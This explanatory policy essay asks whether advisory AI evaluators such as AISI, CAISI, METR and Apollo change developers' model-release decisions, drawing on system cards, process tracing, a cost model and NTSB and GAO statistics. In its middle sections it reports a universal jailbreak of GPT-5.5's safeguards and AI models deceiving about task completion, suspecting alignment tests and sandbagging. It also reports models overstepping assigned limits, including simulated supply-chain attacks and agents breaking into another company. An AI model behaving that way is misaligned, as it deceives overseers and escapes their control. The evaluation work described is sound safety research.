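# Do advisory AI evaluators without veto power change developers' release decisions?

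## Who tests AI models and who decides on release

Before OpenAI released its GPT-5.5 model in April 2026, it let the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, attack the safeguards meant to stop the model from helping with harmful requests. With six hours of work, AISI found a "universal jailbreak", a way of prompting that got past the safeguards on every malicious hacking request OpenAI had flagged, according to the technology news site The Decoder. OpenAI updated the safeguards several times, but AISI could not verify how well the final version held up because of a configuration problem.

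AISI had no power to stop the launch. It is an advisory evaluator, a body that tests or assesses a system and gives findings or advice but cannot block the system's release. Most outsiders who test advanced AI models are in the same position. The question is whether their work changes release decisions, meaning a developer's choice to release a model, change it first, limit who gets it, delay it or cancel it. Something clearly changed with GPT-5.5, but it is harder to say how much of that OpenAI would have done anyway, since its own staff were looking for the same kind of weakness.

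Outside testing of this sort is new. Britain founded AISI in November 2023 as the AI Safety Institute, and ten other countries have since set up similar bodies (Cavanaugh and Camilleri, 2026, *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*). The American one began as the US AI Safety Institute and is now the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI). Two private groups, METR and Apollo Research, do comparable work. All four organizations focus on "frontier" models, the most capable ones, which only a few companies build.

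### Inside the developer

OpenAI's documents on GPT-5.5 and its successors describe in fair detail how the company reaches a release. OpenAI first tests a checkpoint, a saved version of the model close to the one it will release, against its Preparedness Framework. This company policy sorts dangerous abilities into levels and calls for extra safeguards at "High" and "Critical". GPT-5.5 completed 14 of 15 simulated network attacks, compared with 11 for GPT-5.4. In a longer exercise on real, widely used software, it found credible flaws but never produced a complete working attack. OpenAI took this as evidence for rating the model's hacking ability High rather than Critical.

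Outside evaluators test the launch version of a model or one close to it. OpenAI gave CAISI and AISI a checkpoint representative of the launch model, plus another that refused fewer hacking requests, because a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have done the task. Apollo, which tests models for deception and sabotage, also received a representative checkpoint. The models that outsiders test only partly match the product the public uses. OpenAI (2026) warned in an August notice that some outside hacking tests use custom configurations with lowered safeguards. A developer can accept the result of such a test and still argue that its production safeguards address the problem.

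The next step is sign-off. OpenAI's own safety group, SAG, received an internal version of the report on GPT-5.5's hacking safeguards and found that the safeguards sufficiently minimized the risks. The public version appeared in the system card, the document a developer publishes with a model to report its tests, risks and safeguards. Outside testers do not sign off, but the card has a section on AISI's attack on the safeguards, alongside OpenAI's own testing.

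Developers' own testing can be very large. For GPT-5.6, OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an Nvidia A100 chip to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. To add to those results, an outside team with a few weeks and a few experts has to find something the automated search missed, or explain a known weakness better than the company's staff did.

Some of OpenAI's internal tests can stop a model from moving forward. The *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes "blocking" tests of whether the model behaves as intended, which OpenAI now runs before internal use. Staff access is then restricted for a period. OpenAI added these controls after its agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face and after it concluded that Astra might reach the Critical level. It paused internal work that did not meet the new safeguards. Release can also happen in stages. Before Astra's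 launch, OpenAI announced that a group of testers would get the model's advanced hacking abilities first.

A system card can also change after it is published. OpenAI published Astra's on September 3, 2026 and logged six changes by September 29. One corrected health-test scores that were wrong because of a misconfiguration. Anyone who uses a card to learn what outsiders found is reading one version of the developer's summary.

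### The main outside testers

The British government funds AISI, but the institute has no legal right to access models. Cavanaugh and Camilleri describe it as relying on the labs' goodwill. Willing labs can give it extensive access. For an earlier round of biological-misuse testing, OpenAI provided unreleased prototypes of its safeguards, model versions with some guardrails removed, and its internal policy guidance. It also switched off individual protections so that AISI could test the rest one by one.

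On timing, the AI Security Institute's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written before its 2025 change of name, sets out three tiers:

- Automated tests take a few days, or one to two weeks with checking and reporting.
- Tests with manual work, such as new methods of attack, take one to two weeks.
- Full "red-teaming", in which experts probe the model at length, can take several weeks, as can studies of how much the model helps people with a dangerous task.

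Worrying results in a quick tier of testing trigger a slower one. The AI Security Institute (AISI) publishes under its own name, which sometimes makes developers uncomfortable. Its Frontier AI Trends Report states that AISI found vulnerabilities in every system it had tested, though one of two models released six months apart took experts 40 times as much effort to jailbreak as the other.

CAISI is a federally funded part of the US Commerce Department. It gets models through voluntary agreements, which by May 2026 covered Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI (Hatheway, 2026, *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models*). Hatheway doubts the agency's independence, noting that it calls itself industry's "primary point of contact" in government. CAISI focuses mainly on national security, especially hacking and biological weapons. The agreements give it no legal right to a model,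 and its testing time depends on when a developer hands one over. OpenAI's system card for GPT-5.5 briefly summarizes CAISI's hacking results in OpenAI's own words.

METR is a nonprofit that receives models from OpenAI and Anthropic before release. It publishes its findings, which Hatheway counts in its favor. Labs it works with supply compute credits to cover the cost of running tests, which ties METR to the companies whose models it tests, though less strongly than a fee would. METR, too, gets only as much testing time as the developer allows.

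Cavanaugh and Camilleri count Apollo, a British firm, among several in the private testing industry that has grown up around AISI. OpenAI's account of Apollo's work on GPT-5.5 covers methods and results in some detail, but omits who paid, how long Apollo had and what it was free to publish. Those facts matter for judging independence, and OpenAI could easily include them in a system card.

All four testers need to stay on good terms with the companies they test to get access to the next model. This gives them a reason to be lenient, though the results on GPT-5.5 were not lenient.

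### Steps of authority

The table lists five degrees of formal power over a release, from weakest to strongest, with an example of each, and shows where the AI evaluators stood in December 2026.

| Step | What it obliges the developer or operator to do | Example | AI evaluators |
|---|---|---|---|
| Private findings | Nothing, and the public sees nothing | Classified US tests of AI hacking ability | National Security Agency (NSA); CAISI and Apollo, except for what they or the developer publish |
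| Published findings | Nothing, but customers, press and lawmakers can react | AISI's Frontier AI Trends Report | AISI, METR |
| Advice that must be answered | Reply by a deadline, with no duty to comply | The US transport secretary has 90 days to answer the National Transportation Safety Board, which investigates accidents | None |
| Advice backed by a regulator | Satisfy a regulator that has heard the advice | A committee of reactor experts advises the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses reactors | None |
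| Veto | Wait for approval | The US Food and Drug Administration and new medicines | None |

Some public bodies have stronger powers under EU and state law, but these testers do not. The closest thing in AI to a duty to reply to testers is that OpenAI says it reproduces reported jailbreaks, fixes them and tests again, a practice it can end at any time.

The NSA is in the table because of an executive order that President Trump signed on June 2, 2026. He had declined to sign an earlier version on May 21, telling reporters he did not want to get in the way of America's lead over China, PBS reported. The signed order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), published in the Federal Register, gave agencies 60 days to build a classified process for measuring how well AI models can hack and to set the threshold at which a model becomes a "covered frontier model".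 The NSA's director decides which models cross that threshold after consulting other officials. In the same 60 days, agencies also had to design a voluntary framework under which a developer can ask whether its model is covered, give the government access for up to 30 days, and work with officials to pick the trusted partners who get the model early.

The 30 days end when the developer plans to release the model to those partners, so the review comes before even a limited release and possibly well before a public one. That is early enough for the developer to make changes, but the window is short. AISI's three tiers could easily take longer than 30 days if they ran one after another, and according to PBS, some in the industry had expected a longer window.

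Under the order, an NSA decision that a model is covered places no binding requirement on the developer. The text states that the section authorizes no mandatory licensing, preclearance or permitting requirement for new models. *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models' hacking powers* (Stanciuc, 2026) reported that officials finished the framework by the August deadline and that it covers voluntary tests of hacking ability. The White House had not released the framework as of September 10, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*. Because the tests were classified and the framework was unpublished, outsiders could not check what the government found or what it had asked developers to do.

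Hatheway, writing a month before the order, argued that review without consequences is not meaningful oversight. She has a point about formal power, but a government can get more by asking than its formal powers suggest. In September 2026 the White House asked labs to withhold new models from AISI until US agencies had finished their own reviews, Cavanaugh and Camilleri write, and AISI regained access only after 17 days. The same government also shut down access to Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 days after its launch, over an alleged jailbreak, according to AI Frontiers' *AI Jailbreak Disclosure Is Broken. Here's How to Fix It*. A developer deciding how to treat a finding from the NSA or CAISI will have both episodes in mind, whereas METR and Apollo have no such government behind their findings.

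External auditors will soon form another group of evaluators. On September 29, 2026, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX, which now owns xAI, signed an accord with Trump that commits them to internal controls, an independent external auditor to assess whether the controls work, and a board committee to read the auditor's reports (Rugaber, Weissert and Kinnard, 2026, *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to 'self-police' AI development*). Trump called the accord "morally binding". The White House announced no means of enforcing it (Duball, *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*).

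The companies have since agreed to hire the auditors by December 31 and to aim for a first board committee meeting by the end of January 2027. Stan (2026) pointed out in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that there is no deadline for finishing the audits. For now, these auditors belong with the evaluators whose findings are private. The board committee is notable because directors can instruct management, which AISI cannot do. But the auditors examine the company's controls, and such an audit may not coincide with any particular release.

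### Findings, recommendations and verdicts

An evaluator's authority matters, and so does the type of output it provides, which can be a finding, a recommendation, or a verdict. A finding is a fact about the model. A recommendation is a proposal for what to do about it. A verdict is a judgment on whether the release should go ahead.

AI evaluators mostly publish findings. AISI found that GPT-5.5 could complete a simulated 32-step attack on a corporate network, which it did in one of ten attempts. The attack would take an expert about 20 hours, and GPT-5.4 had never completed it. AISI thought GPT-5.5 might be able to attack small, poorly defended networks on its own once someone had given it access. OpenAI's summary of the capability tests doesn't include AISI's view on whether to release the model or on what conditions. The public record on Astra is similar. According to Futurum Group's *OpenAI’s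 GPT-6 Astra*, AISI found that the model sometimes went beyond its assigned task, even carrying out simulated supply-chain attacks, after testers had spelled out the limits.

Apollo came closer to a verdict. It found that GPT-5.5 lied about having finished an impossible programming task in 29% of samples, up from 7% for GPT-5.4. It still concluded that it had no evidence of a substantially higher risk of catastrophic harm from scheming (covertly pursuing the model's own aims) than with earlier models. This conclusion is a comparison, so it would be reassuring only if the earlier models were safe enough, but a release committee could easily read it as clearance. Apollo also reported that the model showed signs of suspecting a test of its alignment in 52% of samples from one test of deliberate underperformance, which further complicates the conclusion.

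AISI stopped at findings because, according to its early account of its work, the science was too young for an outside test to certify that a system is safe. It hoped to define capability thresholds in advance that would trigger particular actions when crossed, which would make a test result much closer to a recommendation. AISI also described feedback to developers as part of its job, including on specific attacks their safeguards should withstand, so testers probably do make some recommendations to developers in private.

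This makes it hard to count how often developers follow evaluators' advice. If an accident investigator recommends a new valve, someone can check a year later whether the operators fitted it. The 29% figure contains no recommendation that a developer could adopt or reject. A jailbreak falls in between, because it implies a repair even if no one writes it down. If the implied advice on GPT-5.5 was to fix the safeguards, OpenAI acted on it, though AISI could not confirm the result. Had AISI asked OpenAI to hold the launch until a successful retest, the same events would count as a refusal.

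## Deciding what counts as a changed decision

OpenAI's response to AISI on GPT-5.5 shows influence if repairs count as changed decisions, but not if only delays do. Fixing a scale of outcomes before looking at more cases keeps anyone from picking the definition that suits the result. The scale below runs roughly from least to most disruptive for the developer.

| Outcome | What the developer does | What an outsider can check |
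|---|---|---|
| No change | Releases the model as planned | Little, unless the evaluator publishes its advice |
| Added disclosure | Reports the finding or adds a warning, but releases the same system | Earlier and later versions of the system card |
| Repaired safeguard | Changes the filters, monitoring or account rules around the model | A retest with the same attack |
| Changed model | Trains the model further so that it behaves differently | Results from before and after |
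| Staged release | Gives a limited group access first | Access terms and dates |
| Delay | Releases the model later than planned | A dated plan from before the finding |
| Cancellation | Never releases the model | Usually nothing, since there is no system card |

The table's order isn't strict, since retraining a model may cost more than a week's delay. One release can fit several rows, and each change should then get its own entry. Advice can also lead a hesitant company to release sooner, if it reads a mild finding as clearance. That is a changed decision too, although the table has no row for it.

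Official terms tend not to distinguish these outcomes. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* is part of a voluntary code that developers can follow to comply with the EU's AI Act. Its examples of "safety mitigations" include filtering a model's inputs and outputs, training it to refuse requests, and staging access to it. A developer could therefore truthfully report new mitigations after an outside test whether it had adjusted a filter or delayed public access for months. The code also mentions withdrawing or recalling a model, which happens after launch and should be counted separately.

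### Repairs and delays

The most important distinction on the scale is between a repair and a delay. Developers generally want their safeguards to work, so an evaluator who finds a flaw helps them do what they already want. An evaluator who asks for a delay is asking the company to postpone its launch and the revenue that depends on it, and to risk its lead over rivals.

If an evaluator recommends nine repairs and one hold on the release, and the developer accepts only the repairs, the adoption rate is 90% but the model still comes out on the planned date. Evidence from a very different setting also suggests that the size of the request matters. British governments accept about 40% of recommendations from parliamentary select committees, according to the Nuffield Foundation, and they accept small changes more often than large ones. Around a third of the calls for significant policy change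 succeed, a modest drop that a single average would hide.

If a developer delays a launch by two weeks to finish a fix that the evaluator asked for, the fix and the delay both count as changed decisions, and the record should give the length of the delay in days.

### What would have happened anyway

A change that follows advice may have nothing to do with it. The counterfactual is what the developer would have done had nobody given the advice, and no one can observe that directly. Political scientists who study single decisions use a method called process tracing, in which they check a causal story against particular pieces of evidence from the case. Collier (2011), in *Understanding Process Tracing*, sorts such checks by how much they prove:

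- Failing a "hoop" test rules the story out, while passing it only keeps the story alive.
- Finding a "smoking gun" confirms the story, while not finding one weakens it somewhat.
- A "straw in the wind" only shifts the odds a little.
- A "doubly decisive" test confirms one story and eliminates its rivals.

Timing works as a hoop test for whether an evaluator's finding changed an AI release. If a developer rewrote a filter the week before an evaluator found the hole in it, the finding didn't cause the rewrite. The change should be compared with the day the developer's staff first heard of the problem, which may be well before the written report. Passing this test proves little. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) describes outside tests as often taking place on the final checkpoint, shortly before public release, so almost any late change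 to the safeguards would come after some outsider's advice. The test can also miss real influence, because a company that knows AISI will test its model may fix problems beforehand.

A close match between the advice and the change is better evidence. For example, an evaluator might report that a model refuses a dangerous request in English but answers when the user splits it across three languages. If the next version has a filter for split-language requests, few other explanations fit, and the evidence that the report led to the change is nearly conclusive. If the developer announces only that it has "strengthened safeguards", the evidence is weak.

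The developer may also have planned the change already. A dated engineering plan that contains the same repair would refute the claim that the evaluator caused it, though the advice may still have sped up the work. Outsiders rarely see such plans. The EU code might help, because a developer that signs it must describe in advance, at a high level, what safeguards it would need at each tier of risk. It must confirm that framework at least two weeks before it puts a model on the market. An official who has the framework can then ask whether a repair went beyond what the developer had already promised.

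Documents from the release meeting would be even more useful. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) quotes a company framework, evidently Anthropic's, under which executives who decide to deploy a model first share that decision with the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust, along with the report on the model's capabilities, internal feedback, and any external feedback. If such documents showed that executives were ready to launch and then, days later, cited an outside finding as their reason for waiting, that would be about as decisive as this kind of evidence gets.

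Finally, an outsider can compare the developer with similar ones that did not get the advice. If three of them made the same change in the same month, a shared cause such as a newly published attack is more likely. This comparison is weak in AI because there are few frontier companies, the same testers examine several of them, and rivals can read whatever the testers publish. Testers may also avoid comparing companies. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* describes efforts "not to invite salient comparisons between companies on capabilities or safety." The developer's previous model, tested without the advice, may be the best comparison.

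Advice can be one of several causes of a changed decision. In a 2019 addendum, Collier points to later work on rival explanations that can be true together. With GPT-5.5, for example, OpenAI's staff and AISI may each have contributed to the repair. Collier also recommends newer methods that replace yes-or-no tests with probabilities. Someone who starts at even odds that advice caused a repair, and then finds a detail four times as likely if it did as if it didn't, should put the probability that it did at 80%.

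### Ranking the evidence

The best evidence is dated documents from both sides showing what the evaluator sent, what the developer decided, and when. METR and Anthropic have published something close to this. Anthropic argued in a February 2026 risk report that its models posed a very low risk of catastrophe through automating research. In a review published in May, METR (2026) did not think the report adequately supported that conclusion. METR published both the original review and an updated version, with an appendix on the differences.

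A second pair of documents covers Anthropic's August report. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. In both cases, a reader can compare the developer's claims with METR's criticism. But each review came out more than two months after the report it examined, so the pairs are better evidence of what METR thought than of what anyone did about a launch.

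Developers that sign the EU code must tell the Commission's AI Office how they decided to proceed with a model, including whether and how independent evaluators informed the decision. They must also attach the evaluators' reports where confidentiality allows. But developers may send all this through a secure channel, so the public may never see it.

A system card ranks second as evidence. It is dated and comes from the people who know why the company acted. It is good evidence of what changed but weaker evidence of why, because a developer benefits from looking responsive and can leave out advice it rejected.

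An evaluator's own claim of influence ranks third. The evaluator knows what it found and when it told the developer, but it was seldom present when the developer made the decision. It can credibly report that the developer fixed a vulnerability after hearing about it, but it usually cannot know whether the developer would have fixed it anyway.

Anonymous press reports come last because readers cannot check the source or the source's motives. They still matter for the bottom two rows of the table, where a leak may be the only evidence. A company that quietly drops a model publishes no card for it, and outsiders cannot see a delay against an internal schedule. For those outcomes, it is better to treat a leak as a lead than to ignore it.

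### Confidentiality and the need to show impact

The people who produce and release this evidence all have interests to protect. Kalkar, Chowdhury and colleagues (2026), in *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations*, describe frontier companies as largely controlling what evaluators assess, who does the testing, who pays and what the public sees. In some older audits, the developer could veto the publication of negative results, according to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026). Researchers who probe models also risk losing access or facing legal threats (*Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?*, 2026).

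METR has been unusually open about how this works. For its risk report covering February and March 2026, it offered companies a "silent exit option" and set a fairly high bar for contesting redactions. It also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor very relevant, but it stands by its conclusions. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could still share its main conclusions about risk, and it had negotiated the right to disclose that there were redactions.

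There are decent reasons for secrecy. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some safety information could help malicious actors and that some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. But whatever the motive, we can't tell from an evaluator's silence whether the developer took its advice.

The evaluator's interest in looking useful is easier to predict. A government institute has to justify its budget, and a nonprofit has to persuade donors. Both will be tempted to announce the flaw that the developer fixed and say less about the warning it ignored. Neither has much reason to add that the developer was about to fix the flaw anyway. So an evaluator's published list of successes will probably overstate its influence on fixes, even if every item on it is true.

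Some critics doubt that the evaluators are independent at all. Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, quotes METR's note that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and concludes that METR cannot be a meaningful check. METR's critical review in May is evidence against the strongest version of this criticism, because a captured evaluator would have been very unlikely to publish it. The ties are still a reason to want documents in addition to METR's account.

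Publishing on a schedule would reduce both biases, because an evaluator with a fixed date has to publish even when it has no success to announce. In *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, Charnock, Williams and colleagues (2026) recommend that evaluators who work inside a developer publish detailed reports at least quarterly. For evaluators who test models already on the market, signatories to the EU code may not block publication for more than 30 business days, except in unusual cases, such as when publishing the findings would increase the risk.

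### An illustration with numbers

A small calculation with invented figures, in millions of dollars, illustrates why the same developer might accept one piece of advice and refuse another. It assumes the developer cares only about its own expected costs.

- H is the developer's loss if harm occurs: 1,000.
- p0 is the chance of harm as the developer sees it before the finding: 1%.
- p1 is that chance after the finding: 3%.
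- p2 is the chance after a repair: 0.5%.
- F is the cost of a quick fix: 8.
- D is the cost of a delay long enough for a proper repair: 60.
- q is the chance that ignoring the advice becomes known: 0.3.
- C is the cost to the developer if it does: 50.

The developer's loss is p1·H + q·C if it ignores the advice, F + p2·H if it makes a quick fix, and D + p2·H if it delays the release. If the advice is certain to stay private, q is zero.

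| Situation | Cost of carrying on | Cost of acting | Cheaper choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No finding yet, quick fix possible | 10 | 13 | Carry on |
| Private advice, quick fix possible | 30 | 13 | Fix |
| Private advice, only a delay would help | 30 | 65 | Carry on |
| Advice that may become public, only a delay would help | 45 | 65 | Carry on |

Before the finding, the developer expects to lose 10 by leaving the weakness alone. Fixing it would mean an expected loss of 13, with 8 from the fix itself and 5 from the remaining risk, so the developer does nothing. The finding triples the developer's estimate of the risk, and it now expects to lose 30 by doing nothing. Fixing the weakness becomes the better choice, even though nobody outside the company knows about the problem.

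Persuading the developer to delay is much harder. It would consider a delay only if no quick fix would work. The threat of publicity adds 0.3 × 50, or 15, to the cost of carrying on, raising it to 45, but a delay costs 65. The developer would delay only if q·C exceeded 35. With C at 50, the chance of exposure would have to be above 70%, and with q at 0.3, exposure would have to cost more than about 117.

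Better evidence could also lead a developer to delay a release without any publicity, but it would have to show a much higher risk than a quick fix requires. A quick fix is worthwhile once the company estimates the risk at above 1.3%, while a delay is worthwhile only above 6.5%, five times as high. If the risk evaluators find is usually between those two figures, developers will often make quick fixes but rarely delay a release, even if they take every finding seriously.

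A partial fix makes waiting even less likely, though only slightly. Suppose a patch costs 8 and leaves a 2% chance of harm, for a total of 28, just below the 30 for doing nothing. If the evaluator criticizes the patch as inadequate and the developer faces the same penalty for releasing with it, q·C must now exceed 37 to cause a delay.

H covers only what the developer itself would lose. If the same harm cost everyone together 3,000, releasing at a 3% risk would have an expected cost of 90, against 75 for the delay. Waiting would be better for the public, but the developer would still refuse to wait because its own expected costs are 30 for releasing and 65 for waiting.

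The least certain number is p1. An evaluator may believe that the risk is 3% while the developer raises its own estimate only from 1% to 1.2%. Carrying on then costs 12 and the fix costs 13, so the developer leaves the weakness alone without acting in bad faith. In *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, Cotra (2026) argues that the science of measuring the risk of losing control of AI is still at an early stage and has no settled methods. In that area, how well an evaluator can show its evidence may matter as much as what it found.

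### New information and added pressure

In this calculation, advice can change a decision by giving the developer new information, which raises its estimate of the risk from p0 to p1, or by adding pressure, which raises q·C, the expected cost of being seen to refuse. Information alone was enough for the fix in the example, but the delay needed either pressure or far more alarming information.

Advice can affect a developer through information or through pressure, and the two leave different evidence. If a developer repairs a weakness soon after hearing of it in private, with no publication in prospect, information was probably the cause. If it does nothing about a finding for months and then acts the week a newspaper calls, it was probably responding to pressure. The clearest case is a weakness the developer already knew about and understood as well as the evaluator did, because any effect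 the advice had must then have come from pressure. Real cases will often be mixed, since almost any private finding could leak.

C can come from the threat of legislation as well as from reputation, because a refusal that becomes known can make a new law more likely. *Voluntary Environmental Agreements* (Segerson and Miceli, 1998) models this kind of threat in pollution control, where polluters and regulators make a deal to head off legislation. In a companion paper, *Voluntary Approaches to Environmental Protection* (1997), Segerson and Miceli found that with a single firm, a deal that benefits both sides always exists, and the firm generally cuts its pollution more when legislation is more likely. If legislation is likely enough, the cuts can reach the best level for society, though they stress that this isn't guaranteed.

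Suppose an AI law would cost the developer $1 billion, and a publicly known refusal would make the law 12 percentage points more likely. C is then $120 million and q·C is $36 million, so the developer in the example only just decides to wait. The FRONTIER AI Act, a bill of this kind introduced in Congress in July 2026, would require licensed outside bodies to assess large developers every six months, according to Kalkar and colleagues.

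Pressure of this kind weakens when several companies share it. Segerson and Miceli found that with many firms, each may be tempted to leave the effort to the others, which makes a voluntary agreement less likely. A developer that delays bears the whole cost and may lose customers to a rival that launches on time, while every company benefits if the delay calms lawmakers. But Dawson and Segerson (2000), in *Voluntary Agreements with Industries*, modelled an industry that had to meet a shared target or face an emissions tax, and found that some firms still had reason to take part. By analogy, a few AI developers might delay a release under a credible threat of regulation while others go ahead. One company's delay is therefore weak evidence about how the next would respond to the same advice.

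## Reading adoption rates and closure statistics

AI evaluators have too few cases for reliable statistics, but some older advisory bodies have thousands. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the US accident investigator, has issued more than 15,700 safety recommendations since 1967. Recipients have carried out 82% of the more than 13,000 it has closed, according to the NTSB's *Annual Report to Congress 2025*.

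That is a high rate for advice that nobody has to follow. But any adoption rate depends on who judges compliance, how long the recipient had to comply, and which recommendations count. For example, one can correctly calculate a rate of either 90% or 12% from the NTSB's figures for 2025.

### How the NTSB closes a recommendation

Every recommendation starts as "Open—Await Response". If the recipient replies with a plan that would satisfy the board once completed, the status becomes "Open—Acceptable Response". If the recipient disagrees, proposes an alternative that the board rejects, or moves too slowly, the status becomes "Open—Unacceptable Response". Only a board vote can close a recommendation, and the NTSB's *Safety Recommendations* page says closing one usually takes several years. The table paraphrases the NTSB's definitions of the main closed statuses.

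| Closed status | When the board uses it | Total it counts toward in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Exceeds Recommended Action | The recipient did more than the board had in mind | Acceptable |
| Acceptable Action | The recipient did what the board asked | Acceptable |
| Acceptable Alternate Action | The recipient met the objective in another way | Acceptable |
| Unacceptable Action | The recipient still disagrees and more argument looks pointless, or it missed the board's time goals | Unacceptable |
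| Unacceptable Action/No Response Received | The recipient never replied | Unacceptable |
| Reconsidered | The recipient convinced the board that the advice was wrong, had already complied, or could not act on it | Neither |
| No Longer Applicable | Events overtook the advice, for example because a company closed | Neither |
| Superseded | A newer recommendation includes the necessary parts of the old one | Neither |

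"Closed" therefore means only that the NTSB has stopped pursuing the matter. The NTSB does not count a promise as compliance, and it takes no credit when a recipient had already complied before the advice arrived. But a recipient that was already partway through the recommended work when the advice arrived can still earn an "Acceptable Action" when it finishes.

The NTSB's *Safety Recommendations Statistical Information* lists an acceptance rate for each year from 1988 to 2008, ranging from 80.5% in 1988 to 82.5% in 1999. It gives no formula, but each rate is almost certainly a running total that includes earlier years, because the rates never move by more than 0.4 percentage points from one year to the next. If the NTSB closed 300 recommendations a year and recipients had an unchanging 82% chance of complying, luck alone would typically move a separate annual rate by about three points from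 one year to the next.

One year's results barely change a cumulative rate. If recipients had refused all 125 of the recommendations that the NTSB closed as acceptable or unacceptable in 2025, the long-run rate of 82% would have fallen by less than one point. That rate is decent evidence that recipients have usually complied over half a century, but only recent figures can show whether they still do.

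### One year, several rates

In 2025 the NTSB closed 113 recommendations as acceptable and 12 as unacceptable, so 90% of these closures were acceptable. The 113 acceptable closures were below the average of 188 a year from 2021 through 2025.

The annual report gives separate figures for the Department of Transportation and the Coast Guard, which regulate most of American transport. Together they had 36 acceptable closures and seven unacceptable ones, so 84% were acceptable. Everyone else, including companies, states and trade associations, had 77 acceptable closures and five unacceptable ones, so 94% were acceptable. At the end of the year, the department and the Coast Guard also had 197 recommendations that were still open with an unacceptable response. The table shows how the rate changes when those are added to the denominator, and gives the same comparison for the Federal Aviation Administration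 (FAA) and the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates car safety.

| Recipients | Cases in the denominator | Acceptable closures | Total | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All recipients | Closed in 2025 | 113 | 125 | 90% |
| Transportation Department and Coast Guard | Closed in 2025 | 36 | 43 | 84% |
| Transportation Department and Coast Guard | Closed in 2025, plus open with an unacceptable response | 36 | 240 | 15% |
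| FAA | Closed in 2025 | 9 | 15 | 60% |
| FAA | Closed in 2025, plus open with an unacceptable response | 9 | 75 | 12% |
| NHTSA | Closed in 2025 | 5 | 5 | 100% |
| NHTSA | Closed in 2025, plus open with an unacceptable response | 5 | 67 | 7% |

NHTSA has a perfect record on closed cases, but it had 62 open recommendations with an unacceptable response, more than any other agency. The FAA had 60 such recommendations, and its closed-case rate is far lower, at 60%, because the NTSB gave up on six others. A refusal lowers an agency's closed-case rate only once the NTSB gives up on the recommendation. The FAA's rate is also based on only 15 cases. If those were a random sample of the agency's responses, its underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from 36% to 80%.

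The low rates in the table are misleading too, because they divide one year's closures by a total that includes disputes accumulated over many years. Suppose an investigator sends an agency 50 recommendations a year. The agency carries out 40 within the year and refuses ten, and the investigator argues over each refusal for 20 years before closing it. After 20 years, 200 refusals are open. The rate is then 40 out of 240, or 17%, although the agency carries out 80% of the recommendations it receives.

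The closed-case rate in this example would be 100% for the first 20 years, because the investigator would not yet have closed any refusals. It would then drop to the correct 80%, with no change in the agency's behavior. The closed-case rate is therefore accurate only if the investigator closes refusals as fast as new ones arrive. With 197 disputes open and seven unacceptable closures in a year, the NTSB may well be far from that point, and 84% probably overstates the federal agencies' adoption rate.

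Comparing the 113 acceptable closures with the 197 open disputes would be a worse mistake, because the 113 cover every recipient and the 197 cover only the department and the Coast Guard. Adding the 197 to the 125 closed cases gives an acceptable-closure rate of 35%, which doesn't apply to any actual group of recipients.

A better method is to follow all the recommendations issued in one period (a cohort) and check how many the recipients have carried out after a fixed time. Every recommendation then stays in the denominator, whether it is closed, open or disputed.

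### Recommendations or recipients

The same annual report gives two figures for the recommendations the NTSB issued in 2025, 131 and 302. According to a footnote, 131 is the number of separate recommendations, and 302 is the total when each is counted once for each recipient. Each recommendation had 2.3 recipients on average.

Whether compliance is counted by recipient or by recommendation can decide whether advice looks successful. After a container ship brought down Baltimore's Francis Scott Key Bridge in 2024, the NTSB sent urgent recommendations to federal agencies and to 30 owners of bridges that large ships pass under. If 24 owners complied with a recommendation and six refused, counting by recipient would give an 80% success rate, while counting by recommendation would record a single success or failure. An AI evaluator that reports the same weakness to five developers will face the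 same choice, and it should publish both counts.

The NTSB's 113 closures and 131 new recommendations use different units, because the NTSB counts closures by recipient, and they mostly concern different recommendations. Dividing one by the other therefore gives a plausible but meaningless rate of 86%. Counting the new recommendations by recipient as well gives 302 and lowers the rate to 37%, which is still meaningless because many of the closures concern recommendations from earlier years.

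The NTSB's website and annual report give different closure counts for 2025. In August 2026 the website listed 67 acceptable and nine unacceptable closures, while the annual report lists 113 and 12. The NTSB states that both count closures by recipient, so the stated counting rule doesn't explain the difference. The website may in fact count each recommendation once, despite its note. Urgent recommendations fit that guess, with three closed on the website and 16 in the annual report. A gap like that would appear if many bridge owners had complied with the same few requests. The share of closures rated acceptable is similar in both sources, at 88% on the website and 90% in the report. The number of acceptable closures differs by 46, however, so anyone tracking that number over time should use only one source.

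### How long recipients had

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO) audits federal programs for Congress. Like the NTSB, it has no authority to compel changes. Its main measure is the share of recommendations from a set number of years earlier that agencies have implemented, which avoids the NTSB's problem with open cases.

GAO long measured the share of its recommendations that were implemented within four years. It reported rates of 73% to 79% between fiscal 2015 and fiscal 2020, 75% in fiscal 2023, and 70% in fiscal 2024, the last year of the four-year measure. The 77% rate for fiscal 2025 allows five years. GAO's *Performance and Accountability Report* for fiscal 2025 attributes the change to the government's problems having become more complex and often involving several agencies.

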